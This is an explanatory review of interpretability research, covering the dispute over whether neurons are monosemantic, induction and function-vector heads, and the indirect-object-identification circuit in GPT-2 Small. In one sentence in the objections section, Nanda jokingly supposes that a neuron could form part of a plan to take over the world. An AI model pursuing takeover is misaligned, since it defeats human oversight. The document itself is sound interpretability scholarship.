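Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Cammarata writes that he had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times, but this time he opened it and spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. He decided that the neuron detects V shapes.

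The front of a car and the face of a cat both have a pointed outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite the neuron, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The pool tables and flames are the strongest of this evidence. A V-shape detector should respond to them as well as to cats and cars, whereas a random mixture of cats and cars would need each as another unrelated ingredient. The dobermann and the snail are weaker evidence because they are neither cats nor cars, so a mixed neuron would ignore them too. Cat legs, the third item in the 2020 description, don't obviously fit a V-shape detector, and neither do the whiskers and shiny metal in the feature visualisation,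 which must have raised the activation to appear there. A V shape may well be the main thing the neuron's inputs share without being the only thing that activates it.

Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has over a hundred neurons of this general type, each of which detects a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If the "dog" neurons that receive the car signal after mixed4c are among them, that circuit would also need a new interpretation. The car detector would be sending the pose of a car to neurons that detect poses, and we would not need to assume that the network is saving space.

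He calls the broader pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one kind of input, then during training extends to related inputs, and from those to others. His example from language models is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who sees only the trained neuron concludes that the two-letter string and the phrase about home repairs are unrelated.

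Cammarata contrasts generalization, which groups things because they are similar, with superposition, which groups unrelated things because they rarely occur together. He helped propose both explanations and now thinks generalization accounts for nearly all apparent polysemanticity. The remaining cases could also come from poor tools, poor explanations, or a network that learned badly. One neuron in a large language model fired on "pr", on strings in Base64 (a way of encoding data as text), and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings and found "pr" words in them. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

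*The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay about the work, quotes him as saying he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as control flow. On this view, a neuron lets some signals through to a region of the network and blocks others, and monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question".

### The two audits

Using modern AI tools, Cammarata estimates in the essay that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, is that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

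Having "one main job" is a weaker condition than having "one meaning", because it allows the neuron to have minor related meanings. The central claim also allows the neuron to do something else at low activations. A neuron for "iy" that also fires on "do it yourself" would still have one main job.

"Pole" most likely refers to the sign of the activation. A ReLU neuron outputs only zero or positive numbers, but a neuron in Qwen3 multiplies two signals, so its output can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Counting each sign separately makes sense because later layers receive opposite signals from the two, but it makes the 90% figure harder to compare with older ones. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent in this respect, then both poles have one main job in only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of neurons. Even those neurons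 have two jobs each, unless the jobs are related, as hot and cold might be. A neuron that was strongly positive for cats and strongly negative for cars would have counted as polysemantic by the standard of 2020.

### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

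*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, and resists being split into smaller parts. The paper argues that a unit can pass one and fail another. If the V-shape reading is right, 4e:55 meets the short-description criterion. It would still fail as a reliable detector if it did not fire for most of the V shapes in ordinary photographs, and we can't tell that from a list of striking examples. It might also split, as one of the two-orientation curve neurons in mixed3b did when Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder to it.

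The essay responds to this kind of complaint by arguing that the standard itself is wrong. Cammarata would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, because the network treats them as similar. He says that calling a neuron polysemantic often means that the observer hasn't found a good explanation yet. The "pr" neuron shows that this does happen. But applied as a general rule, this reasoning makes his claim nearly impossible to refute. A neuron counts as clean if someone finds a theme and as "not yet understood" if nobody does, so no neuron could ever be evidence for superposition.

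Themes are also easy to find after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests that the common factor is that they all come from Italy. But many other things come from Italy too. A theme that broad is useful only if it also predicts which other things the neuron fires for and, just as important, which ones it doesn't fire for.

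Mowshowitz admires the work but points out that the rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% is not a direct comparison. The two figures come from different models and different tests. It is better to compare 1.7% with 70%, since both figures are for GPT-2 XL. The neurons are the same, so the difference must come from better explanations or an easier test. It is too large to be due to chance, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. One could separate the two causes by scoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons by the 2023 rule. If most of them predicted over half of the variance, that would strongly support the essay's claim that the old tools were at fault.

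Nanda also worries that explanations of neurons may be incomplete. He told Hindustan Times that one may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee of understanding all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might combine with a neuron for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The same concern applies to any description that covers only a neuron's main function. For example, the curve labels leave 45% of the output of curve detector 3b:379 unexplained.

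Cammarata addresses this in the essay by comparing interpretation to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each piece one understands constrains the rest, so a whole network may be easier to understand than one part of it. A wrong description of one neuron should then contradict the descriptions of its neighbours. This works only if the descriptions are precise enough to contradict each other, and "mainly V shapes, with offshoots" may be too vague.

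Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, takes no side on whether neurons are the right units but argues that a reading of a neuron counts as a measurement only if it comes with a stated population of inputs, a unit, evidence that the numbers come from the model, and, for comparisons during training, the smallest change it can detect. Wilam's own method, applied to a model of computer code, compares, for example, prompts in which `for` starts a loop with prompts in which the same word sits in a comment or a string, so that a neuron that merely responds to the word doesn't pass as a loop detector. Even then, the list of neurons that carry a construct depends on how finely one measures their ordinary behaviour. Nobody can check a figure of 90% without knowing at least which population of inputs it covers. Goodfire has promised a technical companion paper, which had not appeared when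 IBTimes UK reported on the dispute.

### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if the audits are right, superposition would remain, because a transformer's neurons pass information through the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. If 70% of those neurons each have a distinct meaning, the stream has to carry about 215,000 meanings, but at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another. The neurons must therefore write in overlapping directions, and later layers must work despite the interference. This problem is greater when neurons have distinct meanings, because a network whose neurons all duplicated one another would have less to store.

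In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence about whether individual axes of the stream mean anything. They compared the original axes of 12 language models with randomly rotated ones, which preserve every distance between activation vectors. For each axis of the second model in a pair, they found the best-correlated axis in the first and tested the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The gap is tiny, but the original axes matched better for every pair of models. They found the same pattern when they replaced the second model with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, or with brain scans of people reading.

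They then searched for the best possible rotation, which beat the original axes by a wide margin for models and linguistic features, and by a smaller margin for the brain data. They conclude that the axes are "partially canonical". The preference for the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during it, so it seems to be mostly learned.

Cammarata's claim concerns MLP neurons, not the residual stream, so these results neither confirm nor refute it. De Varda and colleagues call them complementary evidence for studying a network's own units, but stress that an axis can be special without having a single meaning. To be special, it only has to carry more information about something than a random direction does.

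### A test for the two explanations

Recursive generalization and superposition predict different things about 4e:55. To test them, one could first draw V shapes that belong to no object, much as the 2020 team used drawings to test curves, and then edit photographs so that cats have round faces and cars have round fronts. The neuron's activation should depend on the shape if it detects V shapes, and on the object if it mixes cats with cars. A partial response to both would mean that neither description is adequate.

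Drawings won't help with a neuron like "iy", whose offshoots have no visible property in common, but we can also trace how each meaning reaches the neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons by finding the earlier circuit responsible for each meaning. If cat faces and car fronts excite 4e:55 through the same earlier neurons, that favours the V shape. Separate circuits would be harder to interpret, because an offshoot that grew late in training could have its own inputs too. For example, the dog-head neurons in InceptionV1 take input from separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, even though those two meanings are related.

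Retraining the network would probably be the best way to distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could train several copies of InceptionV1 that differ only in their random starting weights, find the neurons in each that respond to cat faces, and record what else excites them. If cats and cars share a neuron because both are V-shaped, they should repeatedly end up together, along with foxes and pool tables. If the network packs concepts arbitrarily, cats should share neurons with different concepts in each copy. Since the pentagon shows that even superposition can favour some pairings over others, the experimenter would need to compare pairs that appear together equally often in the training photographs but differ in how similar they look.

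Existing results on language models count slightly against Cammarata's view. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–4% of neurons had a close counterpart in models trained from other random seeds. If most neurons have one natural job, one might expect more of those jobs to recur. But two networks could divide the same shapes among their neurons differently. One might have a single neuron for all V shapes, while the other has separate neurons for wide and narrow ones. The correlations would then be low even though every neuron had one job. The retraining test should therefore compare which things share a neuron and not require a one-to-one match.

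## Induction heads: a circuit of attention heads

Researchers had to decide what each neuron detects before they could read the curve circuit, and the dispute over 4e:55 shows how uncertain such labels can be. A circuit of attention heads can avoid that step, because researchers can describe a head by which tokens it attends to and how it changes the predictions, without naming a feature. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Elhage and colleagues worked out how it operates in their 2021 framework, using transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers.

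### A transformer as a sum of paths

The residual stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results. We can therefore expand the whole model into a sum of terms, one for each path from the input tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion.

Take a model with one layer. Let $t_j$ be a list with a 1 for the token at position $j$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, and $A^h_{ij}$ the share of its attention that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$. Leaving out layer normalisation, the logits at position $i$ are

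$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which accounts for pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". Each of the other terms follows one token through one head. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product of the two matrices that compute a head's values and write the result to the stream. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and determines the attention. The score between the current token and an earlier one is $t_i^T W_E^T W_{QK} W_E\, t_j$ (ignoring position), and a softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

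Each head in the first layer therefore comes down to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key (QK) table gives the attention score for each pair of tokens. The output-value (OV) table gives the effect on every logit if the head attends to a given token. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so one can record the patterns on one run, hold them constant on a second, and study the OV side alone. (Attribution graphs, a later method, also hold the patterns constant, which leaves unexplained why a head attends where it does.)

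A one-layer model can only link an earlier token and the current token to a prediction. A head might make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". But its OV table doesn't depend on the current token, so the same head must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights.

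With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the tables to understanding a giant linear regression, where each part of the algorithm is clear but nobody can hold all of it in mind. The tables are also harder to reproduce than one might expect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the results were sensitive to subtle details of training. In the best runs, 25–75% of the listed combinations made sense to a reader. If fewer than about 10% do, the team recommends being suspicious of the results, because the reader may be seeing patterns that aren't there.

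### How one head feeds another

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. That output can affect the head's queries or keys, which determine where it attends, or its values, which determine what information it moves.

Two heads connected through values act like a single extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Two layers of 12 heads contain 24 ordinary heads but 144 such pairs. To test whether the pairs matter, they ran their model several times with its attention patterns fixed. In one run they saved each head's output but added nothing to the residual stream, so only the direct path remained. In the next they added the saved outputs to include paths through a single head. The run after that also included the pairs. The pairs barely improved this model's predictions, and most of the benefit from single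 heads came from the second layer.

Some second-layer heads take their keys from a first-layer head. For example, a text might consist of the five words "plum tax owl rope tax", each treated as one token. Knowing English doesn't help predict the next word, but "owl" followed "tax" last time. The table shows, with invented scores, how two heads use this fact.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score from position 5 | Share of attention |
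|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | nothing | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | tax | "plum" | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | owl | "tax" | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | rope | "owl" | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | tax | "rope" | 0 | 0.017 |

The previous-token head in the first layer always attends one position back and writes that token into the stream. Position 3 now holds both "owl" and the information that "tax" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, "tax", and keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Only position 3 matches, so the head attends there and copies the token at that position, "owl", rather than "tax", which produced the match. If the head's OV table adds 5 to the logit of whatever token it attends to, "owl" gains about 4.7, and no other token gains more than 0.2.

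If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect. A single layer could not run this algorithm in the same way, because the key at position 3 would depend only on "owl" and its position. Some one-layer heads work in a special case, because a tokeniser may store " Ralph" with a space as one token but split "Ralph" without one into "R" and "alph". The head then attends from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

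### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The algorithm makes two predictions about the weights. The induction head's OV table should copy, so that attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. And the score that involves the previous-token head,

$$t_i^T \left( W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E \right) t_{j-1}$$

should be high when the token before position $j$ is the same as the current one. The matrix in brackets should therefore match tokens with themselves.

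Elhage and colleagues tested both matrices by examining their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. A positive eigenvalue of an OV table means some combination of tokens increases its own logits. For example, with two tokens, the table $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ raises each token's own logit more than the other's, and its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A random matrix should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices.

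This is good evidence but not proof. The table $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$ has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and describe positive eigenvalues as copying on average. They also consider whether the test is circular, since they chose these heads by how strongly the heads' keys depend on the first layer. But the strength of a connection does not determine its sign, so the heads could still have failed the test.

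They measured that strength by multiplying the matrices of the two heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The published diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads, but a bug in the team's software had filtered out most other connections. The corrected diagram keeps the link to the previous-token head and shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head algorithm is therefore the simplest version of the circuit, and this model had already learned a more complicated one.

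In a test on activations, the team fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended where the algorithm predicts. Like the drawn curves for InceptionV1, random tokens remove the correlations of ordinary data, so a head that relied only on which words tend to go together would fail this test.

Elhage and colleagues estimate that their method of reading the weights can explain less than a third of a normal language model, because MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters and many attention heads interact with those layers.

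### The change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt without any change to its weights.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Suppose the model's loss, the penalty for a poor prediction, is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. The difference of 0.4 reflects the benefit of the extra context. Damage to the model that raises the loss equally at both positions does not change this difference.

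This measure improves abruptly early in training. Barez and colleagues place the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. Induction heads form in the same period, and the training loss shows a small bump. The timing suggests that induction heads may cause the improvement, but a model learns many other things in 2.5 billion tokens, and any of them could have caused it.

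To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key before it. In the example above, the key for "owl" could then include the key for "tax", and an induction head would no longer need a previous-token head. One-layer models with this "smeared key" acquired an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop, and the change came earlier in deeper models. This is stronger evidence than ablating a head in the finished model, which can show only that the model now depends on the head, not that the head's formation produced the ability. However, smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that depends on the previous token, so the experiment does not fully isolate induction heads.

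Olsson and colleagues also ablated induction heads in small attention-only models, and in-context learning got worse. They consider their evidence strong and causal for these models, but correlational for larger models with MLP layers. They describe the case for the general hypothesis as "preliminary and indirect".

In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained transformers on artificial data and "clamped" selected activations, holding them fixed throughout training. They traced this sudden appearance to three subcircuits that interact as the heads form.

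### Function-vector heads

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". It cannot produce this answer by copying, because the word does not appear in the prompt.

Some heads seem to carry information about the task itself. When researchers average such a head's output over many prompts about opposites and insert the average into a prompt without useful examples, the model still tends to give opposites. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. discovered these task representations independently, and Todd et al. named them function vectors.

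Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score heads for induction, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how much each head attended from a repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. This score doesn't measure what the head copies. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples were useless, replaced one head's output with its average for the task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

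The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores are correlated, however. In most models, the function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads were similarly high for function vectors.

This correlation matters when interpreting ablations. Crosbie and Shutova, among others, had found that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, and Yin and Steinhardt initially found the same. They then repeated the experiment but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the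 smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects, but the gap grew with model size. These results challenge strong versions of the 2020 claim that the same circuits form across models, because two models can contain the same kinds of heads but depend on them to very different degrees.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. They used different tasks to select and test the heads, which prevents leakage but doesn't remove this advantage. However, the advantage cannot explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones. Because the experiment spared the shared heads, it also cannot show which role makes a head important when the head has both.

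These results conflict less with those of Olsson and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies measured in-context learning differently. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of few-shot accuracy, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Induction heads may well be important for using a long text, even if they aren't what lets a large model learn a task from ten examples. Many accounts still don't separate these two abilities. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), for example, describes induction heads as key to in-context learning.

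Induction heads may still help models develop function-vector heads. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads cannot account for the early gains. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary step for every head.

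The evidence for induction heads and function-vector heads also differs in kind. In small models, researchers can derive induction from the weights step by step. Yin and Steinhardt identify function-vector heads by the effects of their interventions, and their results are not enough to write out the algorithm that produces the vector.

### When several heads share a function

Yin and Steinhardt also consider that the heads may never have switched mechanisms. Like a polysemantic neuron, a head might perform both induction and something else, and its induction score might fall only because its attention becomes more varied. They think this explanation fits their ablation results less well, since function-vector heads with low induction scores are important too.

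Conversely, several heads can share one function. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head has one attention pattern and often 64 or 128 dimensions in which to move information, far more than it needs to pass on whether a text is in the past tense. A model might therefore divide small jobs among its heads in ways that make no single head easy to interpret.

The phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" show how this could work. Suppose that head 1 puts 0.75 of its attention on "keep" when the current token is "in" and 0.25 when it is "at", and that head 2 does the opposite. With full attention on "keep", head 1 would add 3 to the logit of "mind" and subtract 1 from that of "bay", while head 2 would subtract 1 from "mind" and add 3 to "bay". After "keep … in", the total for "mind" is $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 1 = 2$, and the total for "bay" is $-0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. After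 "keep … at", the total is 0 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". Each head alone makes the error described earlier, but adding their outputs cancels it.

Ablating head 1 would make the model prefer "bay" after "keep … in", but the model would still get "keep … at" right. An experimenter who concluded from this that head 1 handles "keep in mind" would miss its role in correcting head 2. Because there are two functions and two heads, this arrangement is only equivalent to a rotation. It would be full superposition if a model fitted in more such functions than it has heads. Chris Olah, who helped discover induction heads, wrote in Anthropic's 2024 update that a year earlier he would have ranked attention superposition well below ordinary superposition among the field's problems. He added that researchers had made much progress only on the ordinary kind.

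Several heads of one type may simply duplicate each other, so their presence alone is not enough to show superposition. Singh and colleagues found that the contributions of multiple induction heads add up, which suggests that in their models each head does a usable part of the job by itself. When heads are duplicated, ablating one may change little while the others remain, which can make their function look unimportant. Barez and colleagues give redundant pathways as one reason why it is hard to prove that any circuit is strictly necessary. Induction heads also occur in larger circuits, including one in GPT-2 Small in which several heads do similar work.

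## Indirect object identification: a circuit found by intervention

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Elhage and colleagues had derived induction from the weights of a model with two attention layers, but GPT-2 Small has 12, with MLP layers in between, and so has too many paths to read one by one. Wang and colleagues therefore changed activations while the model ran and measured the effect on its answer. Other researchers have since used the circuit to test automated search methods and the criteria for judging circuits, and have only partly confirmed its scores.

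### Measuring the behaviour

Each test sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of them, the subject (John), who gives something to the other, the indirect object (Mary). Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's preference between the two names by the logit difference, which for this sentence is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

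Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. But the logit difference compares only the two names. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, so the model often gives substantial probability to words other than the two names. A circuit that explains the logit difference explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it need not explain why the model predicts a name at all.

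### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching needs a second, corrupted input that lacks the information under study. Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names:

- Original: When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- Corrupted: When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to

The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one of them as the answer. To test head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one would:

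1. run the model on the corrupted sentence and save the head's output at the final "to";
2. run the model on the original sentence, but substitute the saved output at that position;
3. let the later layers compute as usual and compare the logit difference with its original value.

If the logit difference drops, the head was carrying information about the names. The patch preserves whatever the two sentences share, such as the fact that someone is receiving a drink.

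Patching a head also changes the input to every later layer, so this test mixes direct and indirect effects. Suppose head $g$ outputs 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, and adds its output directly to the logit difference. A later head $h$ reads $g$'s output and adds half of it to the logit difference. The logit difference on the original sentence is $2 + 1 = 3$. Patching $g$ lowers it to 0, but this result alone isn't enough to tell how much of the drop came through $h$.

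Path patching isolates one connection, from a sender to a receiver. To find out how head 8.6 affects the query of head 9.9, which determines where that head attends, one would:

1. run both sentences and save all the activations;
2. run the original sentence with every head frozen at its original output, except 8.6, which gets its corrupted output;
3. record the query that 9.9 would compute in this run;
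4. run the original sentence again with only that query replaced, let everything else compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

In the example with $g$ and $h$, path patching from $g$ to the logits keeps $h$ frozen at 1, so the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, and the direct path accounts for this drop of 2. Effects rarely add up this neatly in a real model. Only the attention heads stay frozen while the MLP layers recompute, so a path that counts as direct may still run through the MLPs.

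### The circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and found the heads that affect them directly. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and continued back to the names. The table lists the heads roughly in the order they act.

| Group | Heads | Position | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before "went" was "John" |
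| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and also signal where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
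| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Help produce the answer when the name movers are missing |

The name movers give an average of 59% of their attention to the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers pass the same test with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

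The name movers would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it. Path patching to their queries showed that the four S-inhibition heads prevent this. These heads read the second "John" and could be passing on the name itself, the position of its first occurrence, or both. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence began "When John and Mary", the repeated name was still John but its first position was wrong. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With unrelated names in the original pattern, only the position was right, and the logit difference was still 2.45. All six combinations roughly fit the formula

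$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the signal is unchanged and −1 if it is inverted, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The position of the repeated name thus matters more than its identity.

The position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with ones that carry a different position produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, whereas changing the name but not its position produced less than 8%. In earlier work, induction heads copy the token they attend to, which here would be "went", but this circuit uses their output as a pointer to an earlier word. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also behave like ordinary induction heads on repeated random tokens, so that test identifies a head's attention pattern but not everything the model does with its output. Wang and colleagues did not work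 out how the induction heads encode the position.

### Backup heads and the three tests

To check for missing heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads contributed more. Even head 10.7, normally a negative name mover, now helped the correct answer. Wang and colleagues took the eight strongest of these heads that belonged to no other group and called them backup name movers. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

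As with duplicated induction heads, ablation alone makes the name movers look unimportant, even though they make the largest direct contribution in the intact model. Both measurements are correct. Path patching measures what a head contributes while the rest of the model runs normally, and ablation measures how well the model performs without that head.

The backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is finished. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. To compute $F(C)$, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over corrupted sentences from the same template.

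Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained about 3.10 of the original logit difference of 3.56, or 87%. The MLP layers ran normally throughout this test. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later layers together pushed the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on computation that the circuit does not describe.

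A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a duplicate of itself. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads, so that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, too many to check. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole groups such as the name movers. When a search algorithm chose the heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). The algorithm's choices mixed groups in ways that were hard to interpret. One set combined two name movers with two induction heads and a previous-token head. Nobody would choose that combination when testing the proposed algorithm, but a complete account should still predict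 what happens without those heads, and this one did not.

The minimality criterion tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For each head $v$, there must be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing both $v$ and $K$ gives a substantially different logit difference from removing $K$ alone. For example, with head 2.2 removed, also removing the other previous-token head lowers the logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31. Every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. Backup head 9.0 barely met it, as removing that head changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

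A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. Wang and colleagues left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few weaker heads, keeping 13 heads. The smaller circuit's gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model's average more closely than the full circuit did. It did worse on completeness for random subsets and whole groups, which is the main reason to prefer the full circuit, but the search algorithm found similarly large completeness failures in both.

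### Pruning edges automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit through many rounds of manual experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the pruning. A person still chooses the prompts, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success and the units that serve as nodes.

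ACDC starts with the whole network as a graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what flows along an edge with the corresponding activation from the corrupted prompt. Let $H$ be the graph that remains so far and $H'$ the same graph without that edge. The algorithm deletes the edge permanently if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

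where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the pruned network's predictions are from the original ones. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

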